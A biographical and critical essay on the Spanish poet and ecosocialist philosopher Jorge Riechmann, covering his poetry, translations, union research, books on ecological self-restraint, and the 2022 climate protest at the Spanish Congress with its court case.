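# Jorge Riechmann: life and work of a Spanish poet, ecosocialist and moral philosopher

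## Education, poetry and translation, from 1962 to the present

Jorge Riechmann (Madrid, 1962) is a Spanish poet, translator, essayist and environmental activist who teaches moral philosophy at the Universidad Autónoma de Madrid (UAM). A magazine printed one of his poems in 1977, when he was still at school. He published his first book of poems in 1987 and earned a doctorate in political science in 1993. From 1996 to 2008 he did research for a trade union's environmental institute before moving to the university. According to *Breathing with the Other* (García-Teresa García, 2015), by 2015 he had written more than 25 collections and chapbooks of verse and almost fifty books of essays, some of them co-written.

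Riechmann's poems and essays both support ecosocialism, the view that a society can respect ecological limits only if it replaces capitalism with a democratic, egalitarian economy. Ecosocialists argue that a capitalist economy has to sell ever more goods to keep going, and that because the Earth is finite, greener products and more careful shoppers can slow the damage but not stop it. Riechmann also links the exploitation of people to the plunder of nature and does not expect one to end without the other. The ecological case for replacing capitalism will not persuade anyone who thinks an economy can keep growing while using less and less material and energy.

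### Degrees and the German Greens

Riechmann graduated in mathematics from the Universidad Complutense de Madrid in 1986, according to Herder's *Jorge Riechmann*, a publisher's author page. He studied philosophy at UNED, Spain's distance-learning university, from 1984 to 1986, while finishing his mathematics degree, and then German literature at the Humboldt University in East Berlin from 1986 to 1989. In 1993 he received a doctorate in political science from the Autonomous University of Barcelona. Herder's page lists no degree in philosophy or German, so he seems to have reached a post in moral philosophy through mathematics and political science. That post is at the Autonomous University of Madrid, though the biography in 21st Century Artivism's *Jorge Riechmann* (2014) mistakenly places it in Barcelona, where he took his doctorate.

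His thesis was on Die Grünen, the West German green party, which had entered the federal parliament in 1983. He had begun studying the party while living in East Germany. Comares, a publisher in Granada, published the thesis as a book in 1994.

Riechmann got part of his education outside university, by reading *mientras tanto* from about 1983. In this journal, the circle of the Marxist philosopher Manuel Sacristán tried to combine socialism with ecology and feminism. Riechmann discovered Sacristán through the journal and regards him as a teacher, although they never met.

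### The poems up to 1997

Before Riechmann had published a book, some of his previously unpublished poems appeared in *Postnovísimos* (1986), an anthology of writers born between 1955 and 1962. The poet Luis Antonio de Villena included them after sitting on the jury of a competition that Riechmann had entered. Cimardi (2020), in *La última poesía de Jorge Riechmann y los males de la postmodernidad*, treats these poems as the experiments of someone looking for a voice, with dream images alongside a decaying world partly influenced by Pablo Neruda.

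Riechmann's *Cántico de la erosión* ("Canticle of Erosion") won the Hiperión Prize in 1987. One poem in it offers five "working hypotheses", among them that human beings corrode themselves and whatever they touch, like acid rain, and that going along with the system is enough to wreck the planet. Cimardi thinks the later books keep returning to these five hypotheses, and she calls his whole career circular. *Cuaderno de Berlín* ("Berlin Notebook", 1989) grew out of his first stay in the city, from September 1986 to June 1987. In its opening pages, he insisted that he had written the book from Berlin, not about it.

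Critics usually place Riechmann in the "poetry of critical conscience", a current in Spanish poetry since the 1980s that aims to expose and question the social order. (The Spanish *conciencia* means both conscience and consciousness, and the label uses both senses.) Cimardi uses the definition by García-Teresa García, who wrote the standard study of the current. It covers poets whose work centres on social, economic and political conflict, openly or by implication, and treats it critically. García-Teresa García dates the current from *Cántico de la erosión*.

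Spain already had a political poetry, the "social poetry" of the 1950s, whose best-known poet was Gabriel Celaya. In a 2001 essay on Celaya, quoted in Scarano's *Jorge Riechmann* (2012), Riechmann wrote that its original sin was to speak in other people's name and so supplant their word. He had won the prize named after Celaya the year before. According to García-Teresa García, the newer poets present readers with contradictions and questions and leave them to find the answers.

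Riechmann also quarrelled with his own generation. When he began to publish, the dominant style was the "poetry of experience", conversational verse about everyday private life. He complained in 1994 that a Martian who relied on new Spanish poetry would never hear of global warming or mass migration. In *Poesía practicable* ("Practicable Poetry", 1990) he had argued that a decent poet who knew the trade should be able to write both a love song and a diatribe against Exxon, and that a poet should speak from his life without speaking about it.

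Riechmann has been no more than polite about the label. In a self-interview in *Sobre la amabilidad y la desesperanza* (Riechmann, 2005), he responded to it by quoting the Cuban poet Cintio Vitier, who said he had moved from the conscience of poetry to the poetry of conscience. He dismissed "dirty realism" by saying that he showers every day.

Riechmann turned these ideas into a method in *El día que dejé de leer El País* ("The Day I Stopped Reading El País", 1997). *El País*, founded in 1976, was the newspaper of Spain's new democracy and of its progressive middle class. He wrote the poems between 1993 and 1996, drawing many of them from press reports, and admits in the prologue that he still reads the paper every day.

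The first collage in the book shows how Riechmann worked. His source was "El bello sueño del trabajo estable" ("The Beautiful Dream of Stable Work"), an *El País* article by Jaime García Añoveros, a professor of public finance in Seville. Riechmann crossed out what he did not want, kept the rest in its original order, set it in capitals and broke it into ten stanzas. He added a note in ordinary type to say that every fragment is a literal quotation. The result is a small sermon on the firm as an unstable institution, the job for life as a utopia, and change as the normal condition of a free economy. One line reads "freedom brings many discomforts". The collage ends with the question of whether we really did not know what we were choosing, which Scarano connects with Spain's entry into the European Community.

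Scarano hears two voices in the poem, the economist's and that of a poet who mocks him without adding a word. Much of the mockery comes from the line breaks. Readers skim past a remark in a newspaper column that stability is only a dream, but Riechmann gives "a dream" its own line, which makes the reader stop and think about whose dream it was.

The crossing-out may have removed any qualifications García Añoveros made, so the poem is a poor guide to what he thought. He meant the words that remain, so a reader who agreed with him could take the poem as praise of the flexible labour market. The irony depends on other poems in the book, such as a pair of short ones about two men of 42. "Old" is about an unemployed metalworker who will never find another job, and "Young" is about an opposition councillor at the start of a brilliant career.

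The book is less uniform than its reputation suggests. Of the 77 texts Scarano counts, ten are brief untitled lyrics in italics, about a sleeping lover or a predatory moon. During the same years Riechmann was writing the prose poems of *Desandar lo andado* ("Retracing One's Steps", 2001), which are dreamlike and much harder to follow. So the usual account that he began as a surrealist and became a plain-speaking critic of capitalism fits the books that drew the most attention, but only roughly describes what he was writing at the time.

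### From Rengo Wrongo to the sparrows

In *Muro con inscripciones* ("Wall with Inscriptions", 2000), Riechmann treats the page as a public wall and the poem as graffiti. One piece lists roles for the dissident citizen: infiltrator at the airport, saboteur in the hypermarket, spy on the motorway. He adds, ironically, that people say life in industrial societies is dull.

Eight years later Riechmann named that citizen Rengo Wrongo (*rengo* is Spanish for lame). Wrongo is a crippled man who comments on a sick society to himself and to anyone who will listen. Toledodiario's *Jorge Riechmann rescata la voz combativa y visionaria de Rengo Wrongo* calls him a semi-heteronym, an invented author-figure who stays close to the real one. He appears in *Rengo Wrongo* (2008) and *Historias del señor W.*, which the Toledo publisher Gato Encerrado reissued together as *W* in 2022. Riechmann grants that there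 is something Socratic about him but denies that he is a martyr. The limp makes Wrongo's prophetic voice easier to bear over two books, because it shows him struggling through the disasters he describes.

Cimardi studies two books most closely, *El común de los mortales* ("The Common Run of Mortals", 2011) and *Poemas lisiados* ("Crippled Poems", 2012). In one poem from the first, Riechmann lists humanity's escape plans in order: the afterlife, posthumous fame, outer space (where we reached only the Moon, and briefly), and now cyberspace and the hope of turning into androids. He ends by asking whether it is really impossible for us simply to live on this Earth. *Poemas lisiados* reproduces some pages in his handwriting, in the layout of a notebook he bought in the former East Germany.

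Two large volumes gather most of this work. *Futuralgia* (2011) contains poetry from 1979 to 2000 and *Entreser* contains poetry from 1993 to 2016, so their periods overlap. A first version of *Entreser*, with poems from 1993 to 2007, came out in Caracas in 2013, according to the biography at Lex Books, and the fuller version dates from 2021.

The later books are harder to assign to a genre. The subtitle of *fracasar mejor* ("Fail Better"; Riechmann, 2014) lists fragments, questions, notes and "protopoems". In a description reprinted by Sostenible, the publisher presents *Mudanza del isonauta* (2020) as a manifesto and a collage, full of aphorisms, by a writer who believes that if we took climate change seriously, we would think about nothing else.

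The title of *En el fondo del valle ha muerto Jorge Riechmann* ("At the Bottom of the Valley Jorge Riechmann Has Died", 2022) refers to Riechmann's uncle of the same name. Caselles' *En el fondo del valle ha muerto Jorge Riechmann* explains that the uncle, a young mountaineer, died on 2 January 1957 in the Fuenfría valley, in the mountains north of Madrid. Riechmann writes about this death alongside others, near and distant, and in the context of the larger death he fears for industrial civilisation. The title also expresses his wish for the ego that bears the name to die.

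Two more books were in preparation when Riechmann spoke to Mohedano Ruano (2025) in December 2024 for *A veces somos capaces de completar una caricia*. One was *Segundo libro de los gorriones* ("Second Book of the Sparrows"), and the other was an anthology that the poet Ariadna G. García was editing for Letras Hispánicas, Cátedra's series of annotated classics. Inclusion in the series is a fair sign of entry into the canon. Neither book appears to have come out by December 2026. García did publish an article on Riechmann as a poet and essayist of limits in the journal *Ínsula*, in the issue that Planeta de Libros' *Misceláneo, noviembre 2025* (2025) lists.

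After the Hiperión, Riechmann won the Villafranca del Bierzo (1996), Jaén (1997), Gabriel Celaya (2000) and Ciudad de Mérida (2008) prizes, according to Herder. Toledodiario also lists a first prize for critical poetry, the Álvaro Tejero Barrio, for his book *Z*.

### Char, Müller and other people's words

Riechmann told Mohedano Ruano that young poets should pay attention to the "ten thousand voices" around them, from the slave trader's whip to the bumblebee, and that the usual advice to find their own voice is wrong. This fairly describes his own practice. He cut a poem out of an economist's article, gave two books over to Rengo Wrongo, and has spent more than forty years with the work of another poet.

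Riechmann began reading the French poet René Char (1907–1988) in 1981 and decided almost at once to translate all of his poetry. Char had been a surrealist in the early 1930s, later fought in the French Resistance, and was a close friend of Albert Camus. A grant from the Spanish Ministry of Culture to translate *La parole en archipel* helped Riechmann go to Berlin, and by 2006 he had translated about two thirds of Char's verse into Spanish. His version of *Recherche de la base et du sommet* won the Stendhal Prize for translation in 2000. He has also translated the plays of the East German dramatist Heiner Müller, whose work was barely available in Spanish when Riechmann began translating it.

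Riechmann thinks that poets translate writers they feel close to, and that one benefit is that they no longer have to write those poems themselves. Once René Char's poems exist in Spanish, there is no need to imitate them. This may help explain why Riechmann could translate such a dense and oracular poet and later write a book as flat and documentary as the one about *El País*, though in that book too he names Char as someone he would have liked to be.

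### What poetry can do

Riechmann told Mohedano Ruano that poetry does not transform society or alter the balance of power. But it can help to change the people who will change society, by showing new ways of looking at the world and of being in it. Spanish critics used to argue over whether poetry was a form of knowledge or of communication, and Riechmann proposes a third answer, that it is a form of orientation. *Poesía practicable* (Riechmann, 1990) had already expressed this idea, describing the hope of a fuller life as a horizon that guides action and that nobody should expect to reach.

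The modest half is hard to dispute, and Riechmann has made fun of anyone who would. In his 1997 poem "How to save the world", titled in English, poets write countless poems to save the world. Flattered, the world laughs, pats them on the head and puts them back in their place.

Riechmann supports the more ambitious half of his claim with an anecdote. In 1998 the publisher Mondadori launched a cheap poetry series, with a first printing of a hundred thousand copies of Neruda, Bukowski, Pessoa and Sappho, and offered free copies to the airline Iberia for passengers between Madrid and Barcelona. Iberia declined, saying the reading was too risky and too strong for its customers. Riechmann concludes that the executives feared poetry's power to unsettle people. They may have, but it is at least as likely that they expected complaints about the Bukowski. Critics do not supply better evidence. García-Teresa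 García and Scarano write that the poems wake the reader up, but they are describing how the texts address a reader, and neither of them asked actual readers.

Riechmann said in the same interview that he could still believe in the superior force of poetic or prophetic speech when it competed with the slow and predictable mass media of the twentieth century. He is much less sure of that force against what he calls the brutality of the algorithm.

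Poetry meant to orient people has to tell them something about where they are, and this pulls Riechmann's verse towards the essay. Critics who have examined this tendency mostly approve. García-Teresa García holds that the poems condense ideas the essays develop at length. Scarano counts the essay-like passages among the strengths of a new, less lyrical kind of poetry. Compán Santiago (2024), in *Ecocritical analysis of En el fondo del valle ha muerto Jorge Riechmann*, finds a "cross-border" voice in the 2022 book, borrowing the term from the economist Óscar Carpintero, who had edited an anthology of Riechmann's ecological poems. Some of this approval comes from a critic close to Riechmann, as García-Teresa García has also edited an anthology of his verse and published a book of interviews with him.

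A prose poem from *Conversaciones entre alquimistas* (2007) consists of the thought that capital wants us to believe we are what we sell, when we are what we give. Riechmann had already made the same point in prose, where he contrasted equal exchange with the gift, and a website that distributes free books of poetry put the short version on its front page, where it works very well. It is reasonable to ask whether it is a poem or the last sentence of an essay. Riechmann would probably not mind the question, since he wrote in 1990 that a poem should be conceptually true as well as emotionally just.

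The sparrow poem he gave Mohedano Ruano from the unfinished book is a better example of the mixture. The poet asks a sparrow what we mean by hope. The bird thinks it over and replies that hope is a theological virtue, meaning that it moves in small bird steps and not on the wings of a jet, and that its opposite is cynicism, not pessimism. Then it offers to share a crumb of bread. Riechmann also makes this argument in prose. A strict reader could object that by giving the sparrow so much theology he speaks in its place, the fault he found in the social poets. But the poem has two things the essays lack, the crumb and the noise the bird makes at the end, which Riechmann took from a Spanish dictionary of 1611.

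## Research for a trade union and the books on self-restraint, 1996 to 2009

In 1996 Riechmann moved back to Madrid to work for Comisiones Obreras (CCOO), one of Spain's two largest trade union confederations. CCOO grew out of workers' committees that organised illegally under Franco. According to Herder, Riechmann stayed until the summer of 2008 as a researcher at ISTAS, the union's institute for work, environment and health. Alguacil Gómez (2001), in *Nota sobre «Trabajar sin destruir»*, adds that he ran the environment section of the First of May Foundation, which does research for the union.

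### An ecology for workers

Riechmann's subjects in these years included farming, energy and industrial pollution. In *Argumentos recombinantes* (1999) he reviewed the arguments for and against genetically modified crops and food. In 2004 he summarized his ideas about sustainability for trade unionists in a paper for ISTAS. In 2005 he wrote an article for CCOO's journal, *Gaceta Sindical*, on "joint production", the economists' term for a process that yields several things at once, in this case goods and the harm that comes with them.

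Outside the union, he directed the Observatorio de la Sostenibilidad en España (a body that monitors how sustainable the country's development is) while it was being set up. He was also president and then vice-president of CiMA, an association of scientists for the environment.

Resilience's biographical note describes Riechmann's aim at the union as "something like a worker ecology". MRA Fundazioa, the foundation of a Basque union, has quoted his basic comparison, that environmentalists try to limit the exploitation of nature just as the labour movement has always tried to limit the exploitation of workers. In the essay collection *Tratar de comprender*, Riechmann (2013) takes the reasoning from the economic historian Karl Polanyi. Nobody produces labour or nature to sell it, yet a market economy treats both as ordinary goods. Unions learned long ago that an employer cannot buy labour without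 also getting a human body that can fall ill, and Riechmann wants them to see forests and rivers the same way.

He developed this with Francisco Fernández Buey, a philosopher from Manuel Sacristán's circle. They had already written two books together, one on social movements and one, *Ni tribunos* (1996), offering materials for an ecosocialist programme. *Trabajar sin destruir* ("Working without Destroying") (Riechmann and Fernández Buey, 1998) then collected sixteen articles on unions and the environment. In it, Fernández Buey argued that nineteenth-century workers waged the first ecological struggles when they fought against foul housing and workplaces. Riechmann warned that a cleaner workplace does not necessarily mean a cleaner environment outside it.

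Jobs were the hardest question for a union. Riechmann argued that environmental rules had destroyed far fewer jobs than company and government decisions unrelated to the environment. Other contributors added that cleaning up pollution employs people, and the CCOO leader Joaquín Nieto called the choice between jobs and the environment a false dilemma.

These totals are little comfort to a worker whose plant closes because, as Alguacil Gómez points out, the new green jobs do not appear where the old ones disappear. In the book, the American trade unionist Anthony Mazzocchi proposed a "just transition", with public funds to help workers from polluting plants find new jobs. Riechmann also wanted shorter working hours so that more people could share the work. Riechmann (2010) traces his view of work to his 1997 book with the economist Albert Recio and his 1998 book with Fernández Buey. He was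 uneasy with writers who thought work should only be denounced.

It is hard to tell how much any of this changed the union. In 2005 the editor who introduced the *Gaceta Sindical* issue asked when the union's schools would adopt one of Riechmann's books as a textbook. In the same issue Llorenç Serrano, who was responsible for the environment in CCOO's Catalan branch, wrote that the union had not yet become a force for sustainability, though conditions were good for it to do so. Fernández Buey described a dispute over a factory on the Pontevedra estuary in which the defenders of its jobs were prepared to let the pollution continue.

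### The five books

Riechmann wrote most of his "pentalogy of self-restraint" while he was at ISTAS. Self-restraint (*autocontención*) is his term for the deliberate limiting of human demands, by individuals and by societies, so that others and the biosphere can live. The project was still a trilogy in 2005. The five books, with the dates of their first editions, are:

- *Un mundo vulnerable* ("A Vulnerable World", 2000), on ecology, ethics and technology in an age when the effects of human actions reach further than ever before.
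- *Todos los animales somos hermanos* ("All We Animals Are Brothers", 2003), on how people should treat other animals.
- *Gente que no quiere viajar a Marte* ("People Who Don't Want to Travel to Mars", 2004), on living within the Earth's limits instead of hoping to escape into space.
- *Biomímesis* ("Biomimicry", 2006), on rebuilding the economy along the lines of an ecosystem.
- *La habitación de Pascal* ("Pascal's Room", 2009), on the ethics of having enough, with a title that recalls Pascal's remark that people are unhappy because they cannot sit quietly in a room.

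Riechmann says their basic message is simple and very old. Human beings are limited creatures in a limited and fragile biosphere. If they ignore these limits or try to remove them, they will cause disasters and miss the kind of good life that is open to them.

### Why efficiency is not enough

Riechmann begins the argument with the economist Herman Daly's distinction between an "empty world" and a "full world". For most of history people lived in an empty world, where the economy was small compared with the biosphere and there was usually somewhere else to go. They now live in a full world, where pollution comes back to the people who cause it and fish stocks, rather than the number of boats, limit the catch.

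Riechmann thinks many familiar rules only made sense in the empty world. One of his examples is John Locke's theory of property, which holds that people may take land for themselves by working it, provided they leave enough, and as good, for others. Locke could say this in the seventeenth century because he thought there was plenty of unused land in America. In a full world nobody can meet the condition, so Riechmann concludes that this justification of private property fails.

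Riechmann next claims that the economy is already in overshoot, using resources and filling up sinks (the places that absorb waste, such as the atmosphere) faster than the biosphere can renew them. He dates this to about 1980, relying on a team led by Mathis Wackernagel, one of the creators of the ecological footprint. The footprint is the area of productive land and water that a population needs to supply its resources and absorb its waste. The team estimated that twenty years later humanity was exceeding the Earth's capacity by about 20 per cent. Much of the footprint consists of the forest that would be needed to absorb carbon dioxide, so the figure is a better guide to the climate problem than to the state of soils or fisheries.

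Riechmann is in favour of making the same things with fewer resources, and complains that for two centuries industry has raised the productivity of labour while neglecting that of energy and materials. But efficiency gains reduce the resources used per unit of output, while the effect on the biosphere depends on the total used. For example, a hypothetical factory uses 100 tonnes of steel to make 100 machines. If its engineers halve the steel in each machine and the factory doubles its output to 200, it still uses 100 tonnes.

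Riechmann does a similar calculation for the whole world up to 2050. He supposes that efficiency improves fourfold, the population levels off at 10 billion, and consumption per person grows by 1.5 per cent a year, which doubles it. He concludes that growth would absorb the entire gain. This is not quite right, because total consumption roughly triples if we start from the 6.4 billion people he gives for 2004, so a fourfold gain in efficiency would leave resource use about a fifth lower than before. But he also thinks that rich countries must cut their use of energy and materials to a tenth, and a worldwide fall of a fifth would contribute little to that.

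### Can growth do without resources?

A supporter of green growth can accept this arithmetic and still argue that the economy can keep growing, because total resource use falls if efficiency improves faster than output grows.

Riechmann takes the most plausible version of this objection from Paul Hawken, Amory Lovins and Hunter Lovins, the American advocates of "natural capitalism". They want companies to sell services instead of products. A firm that sells office chairs built to last for ever will soon run out of customers, but a firm that leases them has a good reason to make them last.

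Riechmann grants that this could work for a while, but says the number of hours in a day would eventually limit it. People can buy books and never read them, whereas they have to consume services in real time. He also expects large corporations to resist, because they can store products and ship them around the world, while services need local workers.

I find neither reply very strong.

A company can charge more for a better hour of music or surgery without selling more hours, and subscriptions to films and software have since made some corporations enormous.

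His argument about materials is better. In 2000 he helped organise a summer course on climate change at which the physicist Antonio Ruiz de Elvira proposed covering 13,000 square kilometres, or 2.6 per cent of Spain, with solar cells and using the electricity to make hydrogen fuel. Riechmann replied that this might solve the energy problem but not the materials problem. Materials wear out and scatter, and he did not believe that nine or ten billion people could each have a car, even a very light one that ran on hydrogen. This does not establish where growth has to stop, since cheap clean energy would also make recycling easier.

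Riechmann also suspects that rich countries look cleaner than they are because they export the damage to poorer places and to the future. He was already saying so in 2001, in an interview reprinted in García-Teresa's *Un lugar que pueda habitar la abeja* (2018). The suspicion is reasonable, but exported damage does not fully explain why rich countries look cleaner. Britain, for example, has cut its carbon emissions while its economy grew, even counting the emissions from imported goods. Growth can therefore be separated from damage to some extent, though Riechmann asks for much larger cuts.

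### Why the limits have to be collective

Riechmann does not think that individual conscience is enough. Every company would like a river to be restored at someone else's expense. He compares humanity to the residents of a block of flats. A family in a house on the prairie can imagine that its habits affect nobody, but people who share a staircase need common rules, even if the residents' meetings are tedious.

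Riechmann wants democratic governments to manage demand instead of always increasing supply. They already do this to some extent with water and energy, and he would extend it to transport, meat, fish and minerals, while leaving people as much choice as possible. He would also end fossil fuel subsidies, which he puts at 523 billion dollars in 2011, compared with 88 billion for renewable energy.

Riechmann recognizes that voters may not want limits. He quotes the sociologist Immanuel Wallerstein's remark that many ordinary people want both more trees and more material goods, and keep the two wishes separate in their minds. Riechmann puts his hopes in social struggles, environmental education and a change of values, but it remains unclear why a majority would vote for less before shortages forced it to.

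### Biomimicry

Self-restraint concerns the size of the economy, and biomimicry concerns its design. Engineers already used the word for copying organisms, for instance when they built six-legged robots based on how insects walk. Riechmann wants to copy whole ecosystems. They run on sunlight, and the waste of one organism feeds another, whereas an industrial economy digs up resources and piles up rubbish.

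Riechmann draws six rules from this: keep the physical scale of the economy steady, run on solar energy, close the cycles of materials, avoid transporting materials too far, avoid substances and organisms foreign to nature, and respect diversity. One of his favourite examples is Kalundborg in Denmark, where neighbouring industrial plants use one another's waste. He admits that such cases are famous partly because they are rare, and thinks they could become normal only with much planning.

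Riechmann argues that we should imitate nature because it works, not because it is a moral teacher. This is his answer to philosophers who may suspect a naturalistic fallacy, the mistake of deducing what is good from what is natural. Ecosystems have had billions of years of testing, so he says we need much better reasons for departing from nature's models than for following them.

This answer is good but incomplete. Ecosystems also work through hunger and early death, which he does not propose to copy, so he needs a criterion other than biomimicry for choosing which parts of nature to imitate. The ban on genetically modified organisms, which he includes under the fifth rule, also needs more support than the general idea provides. He says himself that he has not derived the rules rigorously.

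Fernández Buey, writing in the journal of CCOO, thought that Riechmann had dealt intelligently with the fallacy. But he doubted whether human beings, being what they are, could manage the restraint that biomimicry requires. He did not think anyone could prove it either way.

### Other animals

Riechmann's concern for animals comes more from self-restraint than from biomimicry. He writes that without self-limitation there is no way to let the other exist, which for him includes animals. He asks the rich to use a tenth of what they use now to make room for the poor of the South and for the other living things that share the biosphere.

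His further reason is that a real encounter with an animal can make people less self-centred and change how they treat the natural world. By itself, this would show that animals can improve us morally, but not that we owe them anything. The argument about making room is stronger because it does not depend on what the encounter does for us.

Riechmann thinks governments should manage the consumption of some goods, including meat. One of his essays is titled "Can a twenty-first-century socialist not be a vegetarian?"

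## University teaching and climate protest, 2008 to the present

### The university post

Riechmann was already teaching philosophy while he worked for the union. The CCCB, Barcelona's centre of contemporary culture, describes him in a profile as a professor of moral philosophy at the University of Barcelona and a researcher at ISTAS. The profile seems to date from between 2005 and 2008, because it mentions that he began working with the Institute of Philosophy of the CSIC, Spain's national research council, in 2005.

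After leaving the union in 2008, he moved to the philosophy department of the UAM, though the exact year he joined is uncertain. By 2017 he was a *profesor titular* there, according to the publisher Plaza y Valdés' information sheet *ficha tuits para el siglo de la gran prueba* (2017). A *profesor titular* has tenure and ranks one level below full professor.

Lex Books lists ecosocialism, ecological ethics, and the ethics of farming, biotechnology and nanotechnology among his academic interests. He had already written about several of these subjects while working for the union.

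Since 2013 Riechmann has coordinated the Transdisciplinary Research Group on Socioecological Transitions. A socioecological transition is the change from a society that depends on growth and fossil fuels to one that can live within ecological limits. The group calls its blog *Transiciones y colapsos* ("Transitions and Collapses"), a title that leaves open whether the change will be orderly.

In an August 2023 essay in Resilience, Riechmann wrote that the crucial question is what new levels of love, justice and rationality we can reach, not how many megawatts of wind and solar power we can connect to the grid. He thought we were not doing well so far. He draws the contrast between the two questions too sharply, since a country that fails to replace its coal and gas will go on heating the planet however just it becomes. But his view implies that clean energy alone would not stop people from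 demanding more of everything else.

The UAM hosted a congress in 2023 on the ecological humanities, a field that studies the ecological crisis through philosophy, history and literature as well as science. Riechmann's blog links to two postgraduate programmes in the field that several universities run jointly.

Riechmann still appears to be at the UAM. His blog gives an office in the philosophy department as his address, and its newest post announces a book presentation on 20 January, probably in 2026, since the previous post concerns an event in March 2025. The address may be out of date, but Spanish university teachers do not have to retire until they are 70, and he turns 70 in 2032.

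### Books on freedom and the good life

*El socialismo puede llegar sólo en bicicleta* ("Socialism Can Only Arrive by Bicycle", 2012) is a collection of ecosocialist essays. Its title is a remark by José Antonio Viera-Gallo, an official in Salvador Allende's government in Chile, which the social critic Ivan Illich used as the epigraph to *Energy and Equity*. Illich argued that beyond a certain speed, faster transport privileges a few people and takes time from everyone else.

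*Autoconstrucción* ("Self-Construction", 2015) is about the cultural change that Riechmann thinks an ecological society would need. He wants people to work on themselves as well as on their institutions.

In *Bailar encadenados* ("Dancing in Chains", 2023), Riechmann asks how people can be free when so many things determine what they do. He starts with the sciences and moves on to the humanities. In an interview with Irene Gómez-Olano for Herder's magazine *Filosofía & co.*, he said that we should not think of freedom as all or nothing. If freedom comes in degrees, then a person's genes and upbringing can limit it without abolishing it.

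This gives Riechmann a partial answer to people who say that self-restraint would take away their freedom. They have always acted within limits, so a limit on flying or eating meat would not make them unfree. It could still make them less free, so he also has to show that they, or others, would lose more without the limit.

*Ecoespiritualidad para laicos* ("Ecospirituality for Secular People", 2024; second edition 2025) is about a spiritual life for people without religious beliefs, based on a sense of belonging to the living world. Such a spirituality could give people the motive to live with less that the books on self-restraint lacked, but it would have to appeal to far more people than already read books about ecology.

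### The protest at the Congress

Riechmann belongs to Ecologistas en Acción, a federation of Spanish environmental groups founded in 1998. The CCCB also lists him as a member of Greenpeace Spain and of the Great Ape Project, which campaigns for basic rights for apes. He does not seem to have held office in the federation, and the clearest trace of his support for it is only a link to a page on its website, in an April 2015 post titled *rap contra el TTIP*. The TTIP was a trade treaty that the European Union and the United States were then negotiating, and environmentalists feared it would help companies weaken environmental rules.

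His best-known protest was with another group, Rebelión Científica, the Spanish part of Scientist Rebellion. Scientist Rebellion is an international movement of scientists who use non-violent civil disobedience to demand climate action. Rebelión Científica also belongs to Extinction Rebellion in Spain, according to its *REBELION CIENTIFICA ESTRATEGIA 2022 2023* (2022).

In March 2022 more than 4,500 people signed an appeal titled "The scientists who are rebelling against climate inaction", as the Ibiza news site Noudiari reported. The movement then organised a week of protests in more than 25 countries. The protests began on 4 April, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, released its report on how to cut emissions.

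On 6 April dozens of scientists in white coats, along with other activists, went to the Congress of Deputies, the lower house of the Spanish parliament, and threw blood-red liquid at the front of the building, staining its columns. Newspapers usually call the liquid paint. *Todos seremos terroristas*, an opinion article in La Marea sympathetic to the protesters, says it was water dyed with beetroot and that they cleaned it up before they left.

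Riechmann's blog has a page of messages of solidarity he received "after the action of 6 April 2022", so he was evidently involved. It is not clear whether the police arrested him or whether he later stood trial.

### The court case

More than two months later, on 15 June 2022, the police's anti-terrorist brigade arrested 14 people, according to La Marea's *¿Quiénes son terroristas y quién preocupa al Estado?*. IHU (2022), a Brazilian news site, also reports 14 arrests, including that of Fernando Valladares, a researcher at the CSIC.

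Some accounts give the figure as 15 instead, which is the number of people charged. An Asturian climate group explained in a notice on the website Pachakuti that three of its members had gone to the Congress, but only one was among the 15 finally charged.

The police accused the activists of a crime against the institutions of the state. The charge depended on whether they had disrupted the work of parliament. Valladares told La Marea (2022) that they had interrupted nothing and that nobody in the session had heard about them. Two deputies, Juan López de Uralde and Íñigo Errejón, confirmed that the session had gone on as normal. Both were on the left and sympathetic to the cause, and López de Uralde had spent weeks in a Danish jail after a Greenpeace protest in 2009. But the session was public, so anyone who had seen it disrupted could have contradicted them.

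A judge dropped this accusation. Otherwise the case would have gone to the Audiencia Nacional, the court that tries terrorism and other serious crimes against the state. The remaining accusation was of damaging the building.

Prosecutors meanwhile treated climate activists as a security problem. In their annual report for 2022, they listed 31 arrests of environmentalists under "national terrorism", although none was on a terrorism charge. After environmental groups protested, the prosecution service said it did not consider them terrorists and promised not to use the heading for them again. Officials told La Marea that they had relied on police information and blamed the classification on inertia. That may be true, but the previous year's report had already included "violent radical environmentalism" in its section on international terrorism.

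The court began questioning the 15 suspects on 30 March 2023 as part of the pre-trial investigation. Their supporters in Asturias called a rally outside the regional parliament for the next day.

Academics also defended the protesters in Estética Fósil's *Letter of Support to the Defendants of the Protest*, published on a CSIC website. They described the protest as symbolic and the paint as biodegradable and made from common kitchen ingredients. They argued that the inaction being protested could lead to extreme weather, damage to public health and much worse living conditions for most people.

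The prosecutors eventually asked for 21 months in prison. The opinion article in La Marea had earlier claimed that they wanted several years, which was too high or at least premature.

In June 2026 a judge at Madrid's Criminal Court No. 10 convicted four defendants (Europa Press, *Condenados a multas cuatro activistas por daños al Congreso al arrojar pintura*, 2026) and acquitted five. She found that there had been a crime of damage to historic heritage (Rejón, *La jueza libra de la cárcel a los activistas climáticos*, 2026). The five she acquitted had not taken a direct part in the action, and the other four received a fine of 1,400 euros (Público, *La jueza libra de las penas de prisión a los activistas climáticos*, 2026). It remains unclear what happened to the other six of the 15 people originally charged.

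The judge ruled that throwing the dye at a historic building was a crime, although the defendants had said it was harmless and washed off. But Spanish law allows either prison or a fine for this offence, and she chose the fine. This sentence fit the academics' description of the protest much better than the anti-terrorist brigade's treatment of it.

### Why should scientists break the law?

During the week of the protests, CREAF (2022), a Catalan centre for ecological research, explained that the movement's scientists were protesting because the "acceptable" ways of getting governments to act had not worked well enough. It compared them to creatures that have smelled smoke and seen flames, and said they cannot alert the others unless they behave as if there is a fire.

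If climatologists say that civilisation is in danger and then go back to their offices to write the next paper, the public may reasonably conclude that things are not so bad. A scientist who risks arrest is harder to dismiss, because there are easier ways to get attention for research.

The argument fits Valladares better than it fits Riechmann, who is not a climate scientist. A moral philosopher can add a view about what people owe one another once they know about the danger. Riechmann thinks that limits on consumption have to be collective, which is consistent with his support for a protest that took the issue to parliament rather than to individual consumers.

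A deputy could reply that the Congress had passed a climate law in 2021, which aimed to cut Spain's emissions to 23 per cent below their 1990 level by 2030. Scientists can say how such a target would affect the climate, but they cannot determine from their expertise how much voters should give up to meet a stricter one. In a democracy, elected politicians are supposed to decide that. Other groups who are equally sure of their cause could also throw paint at the building.

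I think this objection is strong against anyone who wants protesters to make the decision.

This argument is weaker against people who only want to make deputies pay attention. The protesters did not restrict how the deputies could vote. Many of the people climate change will harm most cannot vote in Spanish elections because they live in other countries or have not been born yet. Riechmann's ethics gives a good deal of weight to both groups, and to animals, which also cannot vote.

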